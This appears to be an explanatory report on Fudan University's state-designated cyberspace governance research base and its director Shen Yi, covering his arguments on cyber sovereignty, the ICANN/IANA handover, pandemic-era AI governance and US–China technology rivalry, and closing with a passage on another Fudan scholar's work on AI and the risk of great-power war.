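# Fudan University's Research Base on International Cyberspace Governance and Its Director, Shen Yi

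## The research base: founding, mandate and place among Chinese institutes

Fudan University's research base on international cyberspace governance (复旦大学网络空间国际治理研究基地) is a policy research unit in Shanghai that studies how states, companies and technical bodies make the rules of the internet. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education designated it a base in July 2018, along with nine similar units at other universities. Chinese ministries use the word "base" (基地) for a university research unit that they have recognised and expect to draw on. Its director, Shen Yi, is a professor of international relations who writes on American cyber strategy and the authority of states online, though many Chinese readers know him better as a nationalist commentator.

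### Some terms

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator. It is both a party office and a state office, with a name for each role, so Chinese pages give the base's sponsor as either 国家互联网信息办公室 (the state name) or 中央网信办 (the party name). A 2018 conference paper, *The Chinese Conception of Cyber Sovereignty and its Practical Effect*, describes the CAC as regulating online content and coordinating the wider system of cybersecurity regulation.

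Much of the international dispute that the base studies began with the internet's address book, the authoritative record of which names and numerical addresses belong to whom. Browsers need this record to find websites. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in the United States, coordinates the system. The central record-keeping is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, and the US government supervised it until 1 October 2016.

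The US government had announced in March 2014 that it would give up this role, which left open who should hold ICANN to account. Han Liyun of the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs China's national domain, described the new arrangement in Shanghai Forum's *全球网络空间安全与治理* (2016), a digest of a session at the annual conference that Fudan hosts. An "Empowered Community" of ICANN's participants would be able to veto the budget and dismiss any director except the chief executive. In Shanghai Forum's *后移交时代的全球网络空间治理新模式* (2017), Han's colleague Chu Nan wrote that it was still unclear how well the arrangement would run, whether the Empowered Community would be effective, and how Chinese participants could gain influence in it.

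ICANN after the handover is the best-known case of the multi-stakeholder model, in which companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments share the governance of the internet and no government has a veto. Cyber sovereignty, by contrast, is the claim that a state's authority over its territory extends to the networks, data and online activity within it. Wuhan University's *网络主权*, a joint statement by several Chinese institutions, defines it as both supreme authority at home over facilities, users, conduct and data, and independence from outside powers.

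### From a centre "in preparation" to a designated base

Shen listed Fudan's cybersecurity research centre as his affiliation three and a half years before the designation. The title page of his lecture slides *音调不定的号角* ("The Uncertain Trumpet"; Shen, 2015), dated 20 January 2015, has the character 筹 ("in preparation") in brackets after the centre's name.

By the spring of 2016 Fudan had a centre with a slightly different name, the Cyberspace Governance Research Center (网络空间治理研究中心), and Shen moderated a Shanghai Forum roundtable on its behalf that May. In May 2017 he chaired another session, on internet governance after the American handover, which Fudan's School of International Relations and Public Affairs (SIRPA) organised with the centre as partner. The Shanghai Forum's preview of that session, *后移交时代的全球网络空间治理新模式* (2017), lists Shen as the centre's deputy director in April. The session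 digest lists him as director in May, so either he took over that spring or the April biography was out of date. The 2015 and 2016 centres appear to be one project that changed its name, though no public document links them.

The April 2017 biography also lists Shen as one of ten people who reported to Xi Jinping at the national symposium on cybersecurity and informatisation (the official Chinese term for the spread of information technology through the economy and government) on 19 April 2016. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Gives Speech at Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2016), a translation of the state news agency's report, confirms the date and says that Xi chaired the symposium. The Fudan Development Institute (FDDI), the university's umbrella institute for policy research, carries an item on Shen's attendance, *沈逸副教授在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会* (2017). Its release date of 1 January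 2017 can only be the date it was posted.

Shen's role is a little less well documented, since the number ten and the word "reported" come from a biography in a Fudan conference bulletin. He clearly took part, because Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, quoted him among the participants as deputy director of the Fudan centre. He said Xi's speech had outlined a grand Chinese strategy for the internet. This was unusual access for an associate professor, and it may have helped Fudan's application two years later. That is a guess, because the CAC and the ministry have not published their reasons for choosing one university over another.

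According to Tongji University (2021), which gives the fullest account of the designation, the CAC and the Ministry of Education held the award ceremony in Beijing on 5 July 2018. Four of the first ten bases went to universities in Beijing: Tsinghua, Beihang, the People's Public Security University of China, and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Two went to Fudan and Tongji in Shanghai. The other four went to Wuhan University, Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, Southeast University in Nanjing and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

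Fifty-four applicants competed for the ten places. The successful ones included several engineering schools and the national police university, as well as comprehensive universities such as Fudan and Wuhan. The bases' stated purpose was to put the universities' teaching and research on the internet to use, strengthen theory and train specialists, and so contribute to international exchange and cooperation in cyberspace.

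The older centre remained in place after the designation. The biography printed with *安全隐私 治理绩效 AI时代各国如何取舍* (Shen, 2020), a July 2020 newspaper essay on how states weigh privacy against effective government, lists Shen as director of both the centre and the base. Two months later, he signed *The Strategic Game among Major Powers and the Cyberspace Security Situation* (Shen, 2020) as director of the centre alone. The two units are easy to confuse because they share a director and have nearly the same name, and translation has made the confusion worse.

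The base has appeared under at least three English names. FDDI's English page calls it the International Research Institute of Global Cyberspace Governance, while a publication credit from Fudan Development Institute (2020) uses "Cyberspace International Governance Research Institute". When the state broadcaster CGTN interviewed Shen in July 2023, it captioned him as director of the "Research Institution for Global Cyberspace Governance", and the Chinese text in Fudan Development Institute's *沈逸教授接受CGTN采访谈中国网络空间治理* (2023) shows that this is also the base. The "Research Center for the Governance of Global Cyberspace" is the older centre. The "International Research Center for Global Cyberspace Governance", which differs by two words from the official English name of Fudan's base, is at Tsinghua, which lists it under *Research Institutions*. It is probably Tsinghua's own base from the 2018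 round.

### What a base supplies to government

On 29 August 2018 Qi Xiaoxia, the head of the CAC's international cooperation bureau, visited Tongji University. According to Tongji's *Director-General Qi Xiaoxia of CAC International Cooperation Bureau visits Tongji* (2021), she said that all ten bases should study and implement Xi's thought on cyberspace governance, research the international rules, and take part in the activities of international cyberspace organisations. She expected Tongji in particular to provide specialised research, advice for decision-makers and trained professionals. As sponsor, the CAC thus set the bases' political direction from the start.

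The clearest example of how this works from day to day is Tongji's base, headed by Men Honghua, dean of the university's school of political science and international relations. Tongji University's *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021) lists projects commissioned by the CAC, including one on international strategy and security in cyberspace and another on cooperation with the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The base sends the CAC regular newsletters. It has also written papers on set topics for the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and joined a Shanghai party committee in investigating local companies, including the chipmaker SMIC.

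Its partners include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the search company Baidu and the security company 360. One item on its research agenda is an approach to implementing "China-led rules for global cyberspace governance". Tongji names five people who run it, from the director to the office administrator.

Nothing comparable is available about the Fudan base, which has no public staff list, budget, annual report or list of projects for the CAC. The Fudan Development Institute (FDDI) names only one member, Shen, in its descriptions of the base. The latest official description, in the 2025 edition of FDDI's brochure, counts the base among 24 research bodies that the institute has incubated. The entry gives the base's designation, host and director, and notes that it has formally begun operating as an entity in its own right. The rest of the entry describes plans to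 define the base's main research directions, build a network of officials, companies and academics, expand international cooperation, and strive for major breakthroughs in strategic research and technology.

That is an odd thing to print seven years after the award. The brochure probably reuses text from an earlier edition, since FDDI's undated English page has much the same wording. But the neighbouring entries show how much an active unit can report in the same space. One covers a second centre with the CAC's label, the Center for Communication and State Governance Research, which dates from 2012. The entry describes seven years of public sentiment surveys and a system that follows 36 mainstream media outlets in 18 countries. It also claims that central leaders issued several written instructions in response to the centre's reports.

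The Fudan base may be more active than its thin public record suggests, because much of what Chinese policy institutes produce goes to officials and is not published. Tongji's newsletters are one example, and FDDI describes similar work with ministries through joint centres, commissioned projects, policy reports and consultation meetings. The Fudan base may do a good deal of this too, but outsiders cannot measure how much.

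Little public work carries the base's name. In September 2020 it co-authored a publication with FDDI and the China Institute for Cyberspace Strategy. Shen gives interviews and signs articles as the base's director. The Shanghai Forum sessions of 2016 and 2017 belong to the older centre and predate the base. FDDI's descriptions of the base list no reports, forums or projects since 2024.

Fudan's name also appears on two joint documents. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), the English edition of the statement on cyber sovereignty, came from Wuhan University and two research institutes, and Fudan was among six further institutions that released it jointly. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists Fudan among fifteen launching bodies. Six of the fifteen are universities from the 2018 list, which suggests that the network of bases helped bring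 them together. However, the launch list gives Fudan only as a university, without a department or institute. The preface names eleven institutions whose experts did the research, but Fudan is not one of them and falls under "other think tanks and universities". On this evidence Fudan endorsed both texts, but it is unknown whether the base wrote any part of them.

### Shen's career and posts

Shen's academic career predates the research base. He published a book on US national cybersecurity strategy in 2013. By April 2017 he was an associate professor of international politics, the director of FDDI's BRICS studies centre (BRICS was then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), and a specially appointed researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research institute in Beijing. The organisers of the World Internet Conference, China's annual internet summit in Wuzhen, had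 invited him three years running. In 2015 he spoke on cybersecurity at the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, and joined a closed session of the China–US internet forum as one of the Chinese scholars.

He was a full professor at SIRPA by July 2020. An undated biography from PubAffairs Bruxelles, a Brussels policy site, also lists him as "Director of the Chinese Association for Cybersecurity". He more likely sits on the association's council than leads it, because 理事, the Chinese word for a council member, is often translated as "director".

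The most recent confirmation that Shen still heads the base is his article *以共商共建共享作答时代之问*, which the newspaper of China's national political advisory body printed on 28 July 2026 with the directorship as his only affiliation. Fudan's news site reposted it on 28 August. The article defends China's proposals for global governance in general terms and mentions AI governance once, in a list of world problems.

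### Other institutes, and who writes Fudan's AI reports

Shanghai also has a cyberspace governance centre outside the university system. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a foreign policy think tank, set up its *Center for International Cyberspace Governance* in 2018, the year of the ten designations. SIIS says the centre serves the cyberspace administration, Chinese digital companies expanding abroad, and Shanghai's plans to become a science and technology hub. The centre names AI security and governance as part of its field and lists one expert, Feng Shuai. Neither FDDI's English page on the Fudan base nor the brochure entry mentions AI.

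Fudan has given AI governance to a newer, higher-ranking body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), which opened on 26 July 2025 at the opening ceremony of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its declared mission is to connect Chinese experience of AI with partners abroad, especially in developing countries, through research, policy dialogue and training. CGAIG has strong support from the city government, while the base got its title from a regulator and a ministry in Beijing. A professor runs the base, whereas Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025) names the university's president, Jin Li, as head of CGAIG and a vice-president, Chen Zhimin, as its executive director.

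Both men still held these posts in the summer of 2026. Fudan University confirmed Jin's in July, and Chen's appeared in the August byline of *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen, 2026). The secretary-general is Yao Xu, an associate research fellow at FDDI, according to the byline of *当鸿沟不断拉大，普惠如何实现* (Yao, 2026). FDDI also houses the secretariat, so CGAIG and the base share a host.

Unlike the base, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) has public output. Two months after opening, it released *Emerging Trends in Global AI Governance Bilingual Edition* (2025), for which a project team interviewed specialists from more than ten countries. A later CGAIG report covers cooperation on AI between rich and developing countries. In December 2025 the center hosted *The Seminar on "Global Governance of AI"* (2025), and by July 2026 it had trained officials and researchers from developing countries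 and helped to found an international network for such work.

Other parts of Fudan also hold events on cyberspace governance, the base's own subject. *When Platforms Meet AI* (2025) reviews a forum on "Shifts in Cyberspace Governance" that the communication centre and the journalism school held that same December.

CGAIG now produces Fudan's main reports on AI governance and issues them under its own name. There is no public sign of Shen among their authors or in the centre's leadership. He may have advised colleagues at the centre, but he publishes his views on AI in articles under his own name.

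## Shen Yi's case for cyber sovereignty

Shen made his case for cyber sovereignty in a 2016 English-language paper in the *Chinese Political Science Review*, two years before the base existed. He argues that rich countries own and run most of what makes the internet work, and that the United States uses its central position to extend its sovereignty across other countries' networks while rejecting policies that other governments base on the same principle. In his account, China is the weaker side and invokes sovereignty to defend itself. Shen would like states to govern cyberspace as equals, but he doubts they will soon.

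A good deal turns on the word "sovereignty", and Shen does not always use it in the same sense.

### Earlier work on American strategy

Shen had studied the United States for years. On 13 October 2009, as a young lecturer, he gave a talk at Fudan on information security in China–US strategic relations. (Shen Dingli, another Fudan scholar of international relations, is a different person.) Shen Yi's 2013 book, *Meiguo guo jia wang luo an quan zhan lue* (Shen, 2013), or "US National Cybersecurity Strategy", is 652 pages long.

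He also wrote an article whose title translates as "Responding to the Challenge of an Offensive Internet Freedom Strategy", probably in the early 2010s, when the State Department was promoting "internet freedom" abroad. The title comes from Fudan's list of his publications, which is not fully reliable. The list also credits him with a physics paper, *Optical investigation of reduced graphene oxide by spectroscopic ellipsometry* (2021), evidently a clerical error, since it gives a political magazine as the journal.

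Two of Shen's English publications from 2013 came out of Global Governance 2022, an international fellowship programme. *Securing the Net* (Abbassi, Kaul and colleagues, 2013), a report that Shen co-wrote, recommended internationalising control over ICANN and curbing economic espionage. That December, in *Developing a Code of Conduct for Internet Governance*, Shen proposed that states agree on rules based on data sovereignty, meaning each state's authority over its own data. He warned that without an agreement the internet could break into groups of states separated by heavy firewalls, and that nobody would win.

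Shen is more hard-headed in his lecture slides of January 2015. He compares cyber strategy with nuclear strategy in the 1950s, when the United States threatened "massive retaliation" against any military provocation. That threat depended on overwhelming superiority, and once the balance of power shifted, it left Washington to choose between losing a conventional war and starting a nuclear one. American planners then turned to "flexible response", a full range of forces from conventional weapons upwards. Shen argues that cyber strategy needs a similar range, because the usual technical definitions of security leave out newer threats such as online terrorism and politically motivated hackers. He advises China to redesign how it makes strategy, change its ideas and institutions, and move resources to where they build capability.

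Shen treats American power as the problem in all this work, and repeatedly points to the gap between what the United States can do online and what others can. His proposed solution changes more than his view of the problem, moving from an agreed code in 2013 to capability in early 2015. Sovereignty is one item in a list on the slides, but the whole argument of the 2016 paper is organised around it.

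### Who owns the internet

Shen begins the paper's argument about inequality with internet users. By his figures, more than 2.5 billion people were online, over half of them in developing countries. Access was still very uneven, with about 60 per cent of people in America and Europe using the internet, compared with less than 10 per cent in Africa.

Infrastructure was more lopsided. American and European companies monopolised the market for undersea fibre-optic cables from the first transatlantic cable in December 1988 until 2008. New cable systems worth $10 billion went into service between 2008 and 2012, and 70 per cent of them served sub-Saharan Africa. Yet large American and European operators and consortia supplied 80 per cent of the investment, and governments and development banks 5 per cent. Five American and Japanese companies, including HP, IBM and Oracle, held 84.7 per cent of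 the high-end server market in 2012.

The 13 root name servers sit at the top of the internet's address book. American organisations ran ten of them: three companies, three government-related bodies, three universities and a non-profit. European operators ran two and a Japanese operator ran one. All 13 received their data from a hidden server that the American company VeriSign owned and managed. Shen concludes that cyberspace has a "center–periphery" structure, in which developed countries provide the infrastructure and main applications and developing countries mostly use them.

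The figures were already a few years old in 2016, but they show that ownership was concentrated. They are weaker evidence of who was in charge. Shen counts Japanese server makers and European cable investors as part of the centre, but nobody thinks that Tokyo or Brussels ran the internet. The count of root servers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all give out the same information, and control over that information matters much more than the nationality of the 13 operators. Shen's best evidence here is therefore VeriSign's role, together with the US government's power to approve changes to the master file.

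China is hard to classify as part of the periphery. At the Shanghai Forum in May 2016, Shen said that when ICANN began, the countries with the technology also had most of the users. By 2016, China and India had enormous numbers of users, while Western companies still dominated the industry and the technical community. He asked whether power in ICANN should follow technical strength or the number of people.

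It is a good question, but sovereign equality does not answer it, because one vote per state would give India the same weight as Iceland. Shen's figures on users support a claim for populous countries, not the sovereign equality he defends in his paper.

### Does the United States extend its sovereignty?

Shen's first piece of evidence against the United States is PRISM, the programme through which the National Security Agency collected data from American internet companies. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed it in June 2013. A former head of the agency defended such collection as necessary for national security.

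Shen then discusses the Defense Department's April 2015 cyber strategy, which called for cyber options to control the escalation of a conflict. He reads American claims to self-defence as a licence to attack any source of threat that Washington identifies. He cites a July 2015 press report that the US government had decided to retaliate against China for the theft of data on some 20 million people from the federal personnel office. The options reportedly ranged from a diplomatic protest to breaching China's national firewall.

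The remaining evidence concerns the IANA functions. In August 2015 the supervising agency in the Commerce Department extended ICANN's contract by a year. Changes to the root zone file, the master copy of the address book, were to go through a separate process involving VeriSign. A three-month trial would restart if the operators, including the agency, found a problem in the data. Shen took this as a sign that the US government meant to keep control of the handover.

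These practices do not extend American sovereignty by the definition Shen uses, which comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a study by Western legal experts of how international law applies in cyberspace. Under that definition, a sovereign state may control the infrastructure and activities in its own territory without outside interference. The US government exercises this sovereignty when it orders an American company to hand over data. Breaking into a Chinese network is an exercise of power that may violate China's sovereignty, but it does not give the US government legal authority over the network.

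Control of the root zone is a much better example. The US government used its domestic legal authority to approve changes through contracts with American organisations, and those changes affected every country. Shen adds that in January 1998 Jon Postel, an engineer who had done much to build the domain name system, redirected root servers in what he called a test. The US government put him under heavy pressure, and the old arrangement was back within a week.

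Shen has one strong case and two that use "sovereignty" to mean how far a state's power reaches. One of his 2015 slides uses separate terms for these ideas, "projection of sovereignty" and "boundary of jurisdiction", but the 2016 paper treats them as one.

His charge that Washington denies the principle to others is also too strong, and Shen himself qualified it in a report on China–US relations dated March 2016. He wrote that the United States does not really reject cyber sovereignty in word or deed. In his description, the United States accepts that states have jurisdiction over critical infrastructure and companies on their territory, but holds that they must not use it to block cross-border data flows. It also claims the greatest possible freedom of action for itself, with some regard for how other states will react.

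The remaining charge, of double standards, is more plausible. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015), by the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, examines a code that China, Russia and two Central Asian states submitted to the United Nations in 2011 and revised in 2015. Citizen Lab had serious concerns about the code but accepted that Snowden's disclosures had lent credibility to the accusation that the United States and its intelligence allies exploit a dominant position.

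Shen has a double standard of his own. In the March report he discusses the theft of records from the US personnel office, which many Americans blamed on China. He quotes the US director of national intelligence, who told Congress that the theft was traditional intelligence gathering and no different from what the United States does. Shen agrees, and complains that Washington conflated it with commercial theft to put pressure on China. But if stealing the records of 20 million people is normal espionage, it is hard to see why PRISM should count as an extension of sovereignty. His best reply would be a fair point about unequal resources: PRISM worked through companies that served the whole world, an advantage China did not have.

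### Rival plans for reform

In the second half of the paper, Shen asks what could replace American control. He starts from a 2005 report in which a United Nations working group found that the US government unilaterally controlled the root zone. Little changed until Washington, under pressure after PRISM, announced the handover in March 2014.

Shen is not satisfied with the multi-stakeholder model as a successor. At ICANN, governments sit on an advisory committee that can comment on public policy but cannot make decisions. A small board of professionals makes the final decisions. Shen calls this a "top-down" system, although in his own account proposals start in the committees and go up to the board.

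He considers two alternatives. Brazil and its partners proposed a mild one at the NETmundial meeting in São Paulo in April 2014. They wanted to strengthen the governments' committee gradually and to separate ICANN's policymaking from its management of the root servers. ICANN would oversee only the three root servers that it and VeriSign ran. Shen sees the plan as a limited compromise with Washington that ultimately depends on the dominant country disciplining itself.

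India made a bolder proposal in Busan later that year, that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are states, should take over from ICANN. Each country would keep data resources under its own jurisdiction, and outsiders would reach them through a country code, much as in international telephone dialling. The United States refused outright. It had already said that it would not hand its role to governments, and by Shen's account it could suspend the transfer if the Indian plan prevailed.

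Shen expects both plans to fail. He thinks nobody will build an order based on sovereign equality in the foreseeable future. He advises patience until the balance of power changes and a dominant actor emerges that believes in sovereign equality, practises it and restrains itself.

This conclusion is strange because Shen has just dismissed the Brazilian plan for relying on a dominant power's self-discipline, and his own solution relies on the same thing. He does not name the future power, but the next part of the paper is about the rise of China. Readers outside China may well wonder why they should trust one dominant state more than another. The paper includes no mechanism, such as a court, a veto or a treaty, to hold the new power to its promise.

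Nor does Shen's survey of reform plans include a Chinese one.

### Is China's use of sovereignty defensive?

Shen presents China's position as a response to events. Around 2009, the US government began to promote internet freedom, which he describes as encouraging non-governmental organisations to bring about peaceful regime change. In 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a report on Chinese hacking, and Snowden revealed PRISM. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial espionage. Shen writes that these shocks persuaded Beijing to make cybersecurity a top priority and sovereignty its main legal basis. Beijing distrusts the multi-stakeholder model, fearing that the United States will use its technical lead to dominate it.

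Tai and Zhu (2022), in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty*, support part of this story. They trace the doctrine's official debut to a government white paper of June 2010. The doctrine was reactive, since the white paper defended Chinese censorship after the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, had criticised it in a speech on internet freedom that January. But Tai and Zhu find that Chinese writers made Clinton's challenge look more radical than it was. Several quoted her as calling for information to flow free of state sovereignty, which she had not said.

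Shen draws four elements of cyber sovereignty from Xi Jinping's speeches. A state may manage the flow of information inside its territory and make its own internet policy. All states should have roughly equal rights in making international rules, and they should respect one another's sovereignty. Managing information includes deciding what Chinese citizens may read and write. That control may be a reaction to foreign pressure, but it is defensive only if what citizens read and write is itself a foreign threat. Shen's paper discusses foreign pressure at length but does not address what citizens may claim against their own government.

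Tai and Zhu argue that Chinese officials and scholars often attach "sovereignty" to policy areas in which the state feels its authority slipping. They call the resulting phrases, such as educational, cultural, judicial and currency sovereignty, "compound sovereignty". The word recalls the unequal treaties of the nineteenth century, when foreign powers forced China to give up territory and control over its tariffs, so it carries an emotional weight in China that it lacks in most Western countries. By describing censorship as a matter of sovereignty, the government can present an often unpopular policy as proof that it is protecting the nation. The foreign threat may be real, but the doctrine would be useful to the government even if the threat were small.

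Shen's own aims abroad also went beyond defence. In the March 2016 report, he says that China's growing strength requires more freedom of action in cyberspace, where every great power needs to project force and protect its interests. He writes that respecting cyber sovereignty includes respecting states' "reasonable actions" there, such as gathering intelligence and developing the necessary capabilities for attack as well as defence. In his paper, he condemns the United States for much the same conduct.

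A version of his claim is reasonable. China had less power online than the United States, and in the same report Shen describes China's main tools as legislation, jurisdiction at home and negotiated cooperation abroad, though a weaker state may also want offensive weapons as a deterrent. But this describes China's position at the time. It does not show that sovereignty is defensive as a principle, or how a stronger China would behave.

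### After the IANA handover

When the handover took effect in October 2016, Washington lost its power to approve changes to the root zone. Shen had wrongly suspected that the United States would find a way to keep it. His broader forecast was more accurate, since authority passed to ICANN's own community, in which governments still mainly advise, and no order based on sovereign equality appeared.

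Shen's view of the handover shifted before it took place. The paper treats the process as a case of American control, but in March 2016 he called the transfer plan an important step towards fairer and more reasonable governance of the internet. Two months later, at the Shanghai Forum, he said that the transfer and the reform of ICANN had symbolic significance. The three judgements do not strictly contradict one another, since a symbolic step can be important and the country taking it can try to control the terms. But the paper is much less favourable to the handover than his 2016 remarks.

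According to the programme for Shen's 2017 session at the Shanghai Forum, the handover ended nearly 20 years of unilateral monopoly over the internet's core resources and would help to narrow the digital divide. But the programme also refers to continuing American "unilateral control" of global cyberspace, and to a contest over rules that China now faces.

Both statements can be true only if "control" came to mean something broader. Until October 2016 the complaint was about a legal power set out in a public contract, and afterwards it was about American companies, technology and influence. Those advantages are real, but handing over the IANA functions could not have removed them. Shen and his colleagues could have replied more narrowly that ICANN is still subject to American law, so US courts and legislators keep some authority over it. That would have preserved their original complaint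 about legal sovereignty.

The speakers in May 2017 focused less on the old dispute than on what came next. Shanghai Forum's *Digital Governance* (2017), the English digest of the session, records no remarks by Shen. Roman Chukov, who headed a Russian centre for international initiatives, said that Western countries still dominated most of cyberspace and that power over it should be shared. Xu Weidi of China's National Defence University thought the success of governance would depend on the direction the United States took. He also said that Washington did not deny cyber sovereignty but deliberately kept quiet about it to expand its markets. This last claim is close to what Shen had written in his March report but differs from the charge in his paper.

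### A doctrine without a settled meaning

Shen admits near the end of the paper that China had yet to define cyber sovereignty precisely. In *China's Solution to Global Cyber Governance*, Zeng, Stevens and Chen (2017) studied the wider debate inside China and similarly found its accounts of internet sovereignty fragmented and underdeveloped.

Tai and Zhu reached a similar conclusion from official documents, 133 articles in the *People's Daily* and 199 essays from a forum on cyber strategy. Military writers used the term for defence against online threats, while writers close to the foreign ministry used it for equality in international institutions. Others meant independence from foreign technology or the protection of data. Tai and Zhu cite a 2014 article by Shen as an example of another meaning, the free flow of data that China's technology sector needs. By March 2016 Shen was describing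 the Chinese position as putting sovereignty above the free flow of data.

This much vagueness weakens the doctrine as a rule for states, because a government cannot comply without knowing what the rule forbids. Tai and Zhu point out that China has backed few concrete reforms of internet governance. Its main attempt, a failed 2012 effort to give the International Telecommunication Union a larger role, came before most of the campaign for cyber sovereignty. Tai and Zhu call the campaign abroad "remarkably unsuccessful".

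McKune and Ahmed (2018) disagree, considering internet sovereignty a "relatively successful" norm that Beijing has promoted to developing countries as a way to protect their digital interests. They also identify three purposes behind it: internet governance, national defence and control of influence inside China. In *Sovereignty Fever*, Wu likewise sees sovereignty claims multiplying and the global online order becoming more territorial.

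The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. More governments now talk about online sovereignty, which supports McKune and Ahmed's view. But Tai and Zhu note that the experts who warned in the German parliament of a loss of "digital sovereignty" are unlikely to support censorship on the Chinese scale, so wider use of the word is poor evidence that China's version of the idea has spread. The term is loose enough to use easily in new areas, and Shen has since applied it to AI.

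## Writing on AI governance and US–China technology competition

In his 2016 paper, Shen treated sovereignty as a right that weaker countries could invoke against American power. When he turned to AI in July 2020, he instead emphasized the state's ability to get things done. In an essay he signed as the base's director, published in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* on 23 July, he argued that technology only makes better government possible, and that people, acting through sovereign states, decide whether government improves. Nearly all the essay's evidence comes from Covid-19.

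### The pandemic as a test of governments

Shen starts from the usual way to stop an infectious disease, which is to control the source, cut transmission and protect the people most at risk. Phones record where people have been, so software can pick out a patient's close contacts and officials can isolate them quickly. Image recognition speeds up diagnosis from medical scans. Online shopping, teaching and entertainment make restrictions easier to bear.

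He then compares two ways of tracing contacts. China's health codes, which people showed on their phones, drew on location data that the authorities could use centrally. The European Union favoured a decentralised design in which nearby phones exchange random numbers over Bluetooth, so authorities do not need a record of anyone's movements. Shen writes that the Chinese design greatly improves results but creates new problems for data security and privacy, while the European one gives up some effectiveness to protect privacy, for reasons of history and culture.

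Shen describes the trade-off fairly and does not claim that the Chinese system had no drawbacks. But he has no figures for how many infections either design prevented. He could hardly have had any for Europe, since Germany had released its app only in June.

Shen's main evidence is the United States, which had less than 5 per cent of the world's population but 26 per cent of confirmed cases and 23 per cent of deaths, despite its lead in information technology and capital. He concludes that a country's capacity to govern matters most in the end.

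The American figures show that technology was not enough, but they do not establish that governing capacity made the difference, because countries differed in many other ways, including when the virus arrived, how old the population was and whether people remembered an earlier epidemic. Confirmed cases also depend on how much a country tests. South Korea and New Zealand, both democracies, kept deaths very low that year, so even if outcomes did measure capacity, they would not be evidence for one political system over another.

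Shen gave a different explanation less than two months later, in a talk on great-power rivalry and cybersecurity. A Shanghai government press site posted the English text, dated 7 September 2020. He says countries chose between putting lives first and putting the economy first. In his account, China chose lives and brought the whole country close to a standstill, while the United States, with the world's best medical and technological conditions, worried too much about share prices. If he is right, the American death toll reflects its leaders' priorities more than its government's capacity. Shen needs other evidence to distinguish the effects of priorities from those of capacity.

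The rest of the talk mostly repeats the essay and contains little about cybersecurity. Its one new idea is that a country's ability to govern should become a "currency" with a market price. Shen presumably means that a reputation for competence will have value abroad.

Later events weakened the comparison. Shanghai spent about two months in lockdown in the spring of 2022. That December the government dropped most of its controls within weeks, although many old people lacked booster shots, and the virus spread across the country. Outside estimates of deaths were many times the official count. China probably still lost fewer people per head than the United States over the whole pandemic, so Shen was not entirely wrong about the result. But largely the same institutions performed very well in 2020 and badly in 2022, so the death toll on any one date is a poor measure of capacity.

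In June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou misused the health codes by turning people's codes red to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits. The city later punished five officials. Shen had been right to ask in the essay how to keep such tools from intruding deeply into private life, but he relies on the state to use technology responsibly and names nobody who could prevent it from misusing that technology.

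### Shared data

Towards the end of the essay, Shen moves from the pandemic to international rules. He complains of false information, of actors who use online platforms to shift blame, and of ordinary users being stirred into extreme emotion. He rejects splitting up the global network as a remedy and argues that states should instead let data move quickly across borders, share strategic data resources, agree on norms of conduct and build trust. He admits that this is one of the more optimistic scenarios.

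In March 2016, he had described China's position as putting sovereignty above the free flow of data. The two views are compatible if each state decides what to share, but then it is hard to see why any state would share data it considers strategic. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and important data inside the country. Shen treats trust as the foundation of the scheme and as something states have yet to build, but he proposes no treaty or organisation to help them start building it.

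### Chips, and Shen's recent writing

Shen has also written about American chip policy with Mo Fei, a doctoral candidate. According to Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates, the Fudan Development Institute published their study, *From "Prevention" to "Containment"*. It is about the "securitisation" of American semiconductor policy, a term international relations scholars use when a government presents an issue as a security threat and so justifies measures it could not otherwise defend. The title suggests an account in which Washington first guarded particular technologies and later tried to hold back China's industry as a whole. Because the study came from the umbrella institute, it is better evidence of Shen's interests than of the base's work.

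His position on more recent disputes, such as those over Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), is much harder to determine. He may still have a view despite having little in print on them, since he makes regular videos and writes opinion pieces. His clearest recent statement as the base's director is the July 2026 article on global governance, and readers need to know the official line to understand it.

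Xi Jinping set out that position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, as Jiang Tianjiao (2026) of Fudan records in *WAICO落地后，推动全球南方人工智能合作还需打通三个堵点*. In Chen's summary for the *People's Daily*, China wants AI to be open and shared, stay under human control and respect cultural differences, and it wants every country to have an equal part in making the rules. It also wants the United Nations to be the main channel, supported by a new World AI Cooperation Organization, and says no state should stretch "national security" or put its own security above that of others.

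Shen restates the general principles behind this position: sovereign equality, the authority of the United Nations and opposition to double standards. He takes several of them directly from a government white paper. He also writes that great powers should take the lead in equality, good faith and cooperation, and that China both advocates and practises these ideas. This connects with his earlier work. In 2016 he was still waiting for a dominant power like that, and ten years later the article seems to give China that role. However, the article is weak evidence of what Shen thinks because it consists largely of official phrases.

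### Cai Cuihong's "symbiotic rivalry"

Other Fudan scholars have written about AI at much greater length. Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies and deputy director of CGAIG, Fudan's AI governance centre, asks whether AI makes war between China and the United States more likely. *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* (Cai, 2025), or "Beyond the Thucydides Trap?", starts from the American political scientist Graham Allison's argument that a rising power frightens the established one and that this fear often leads to war.

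Cai accepts that AI makes this danger worse in several ways. It can shift the balance of power in a few years instead of decades. Rivals could count each other's nuclear warheads, but they cannot easily judge what the other side's models can do, so they may overreact. Almost any civilian advance might have a military use. Each side also fears that time is against it. Washington worries that its lead is running out, and Beijing worries that export controls will lock it into second place.

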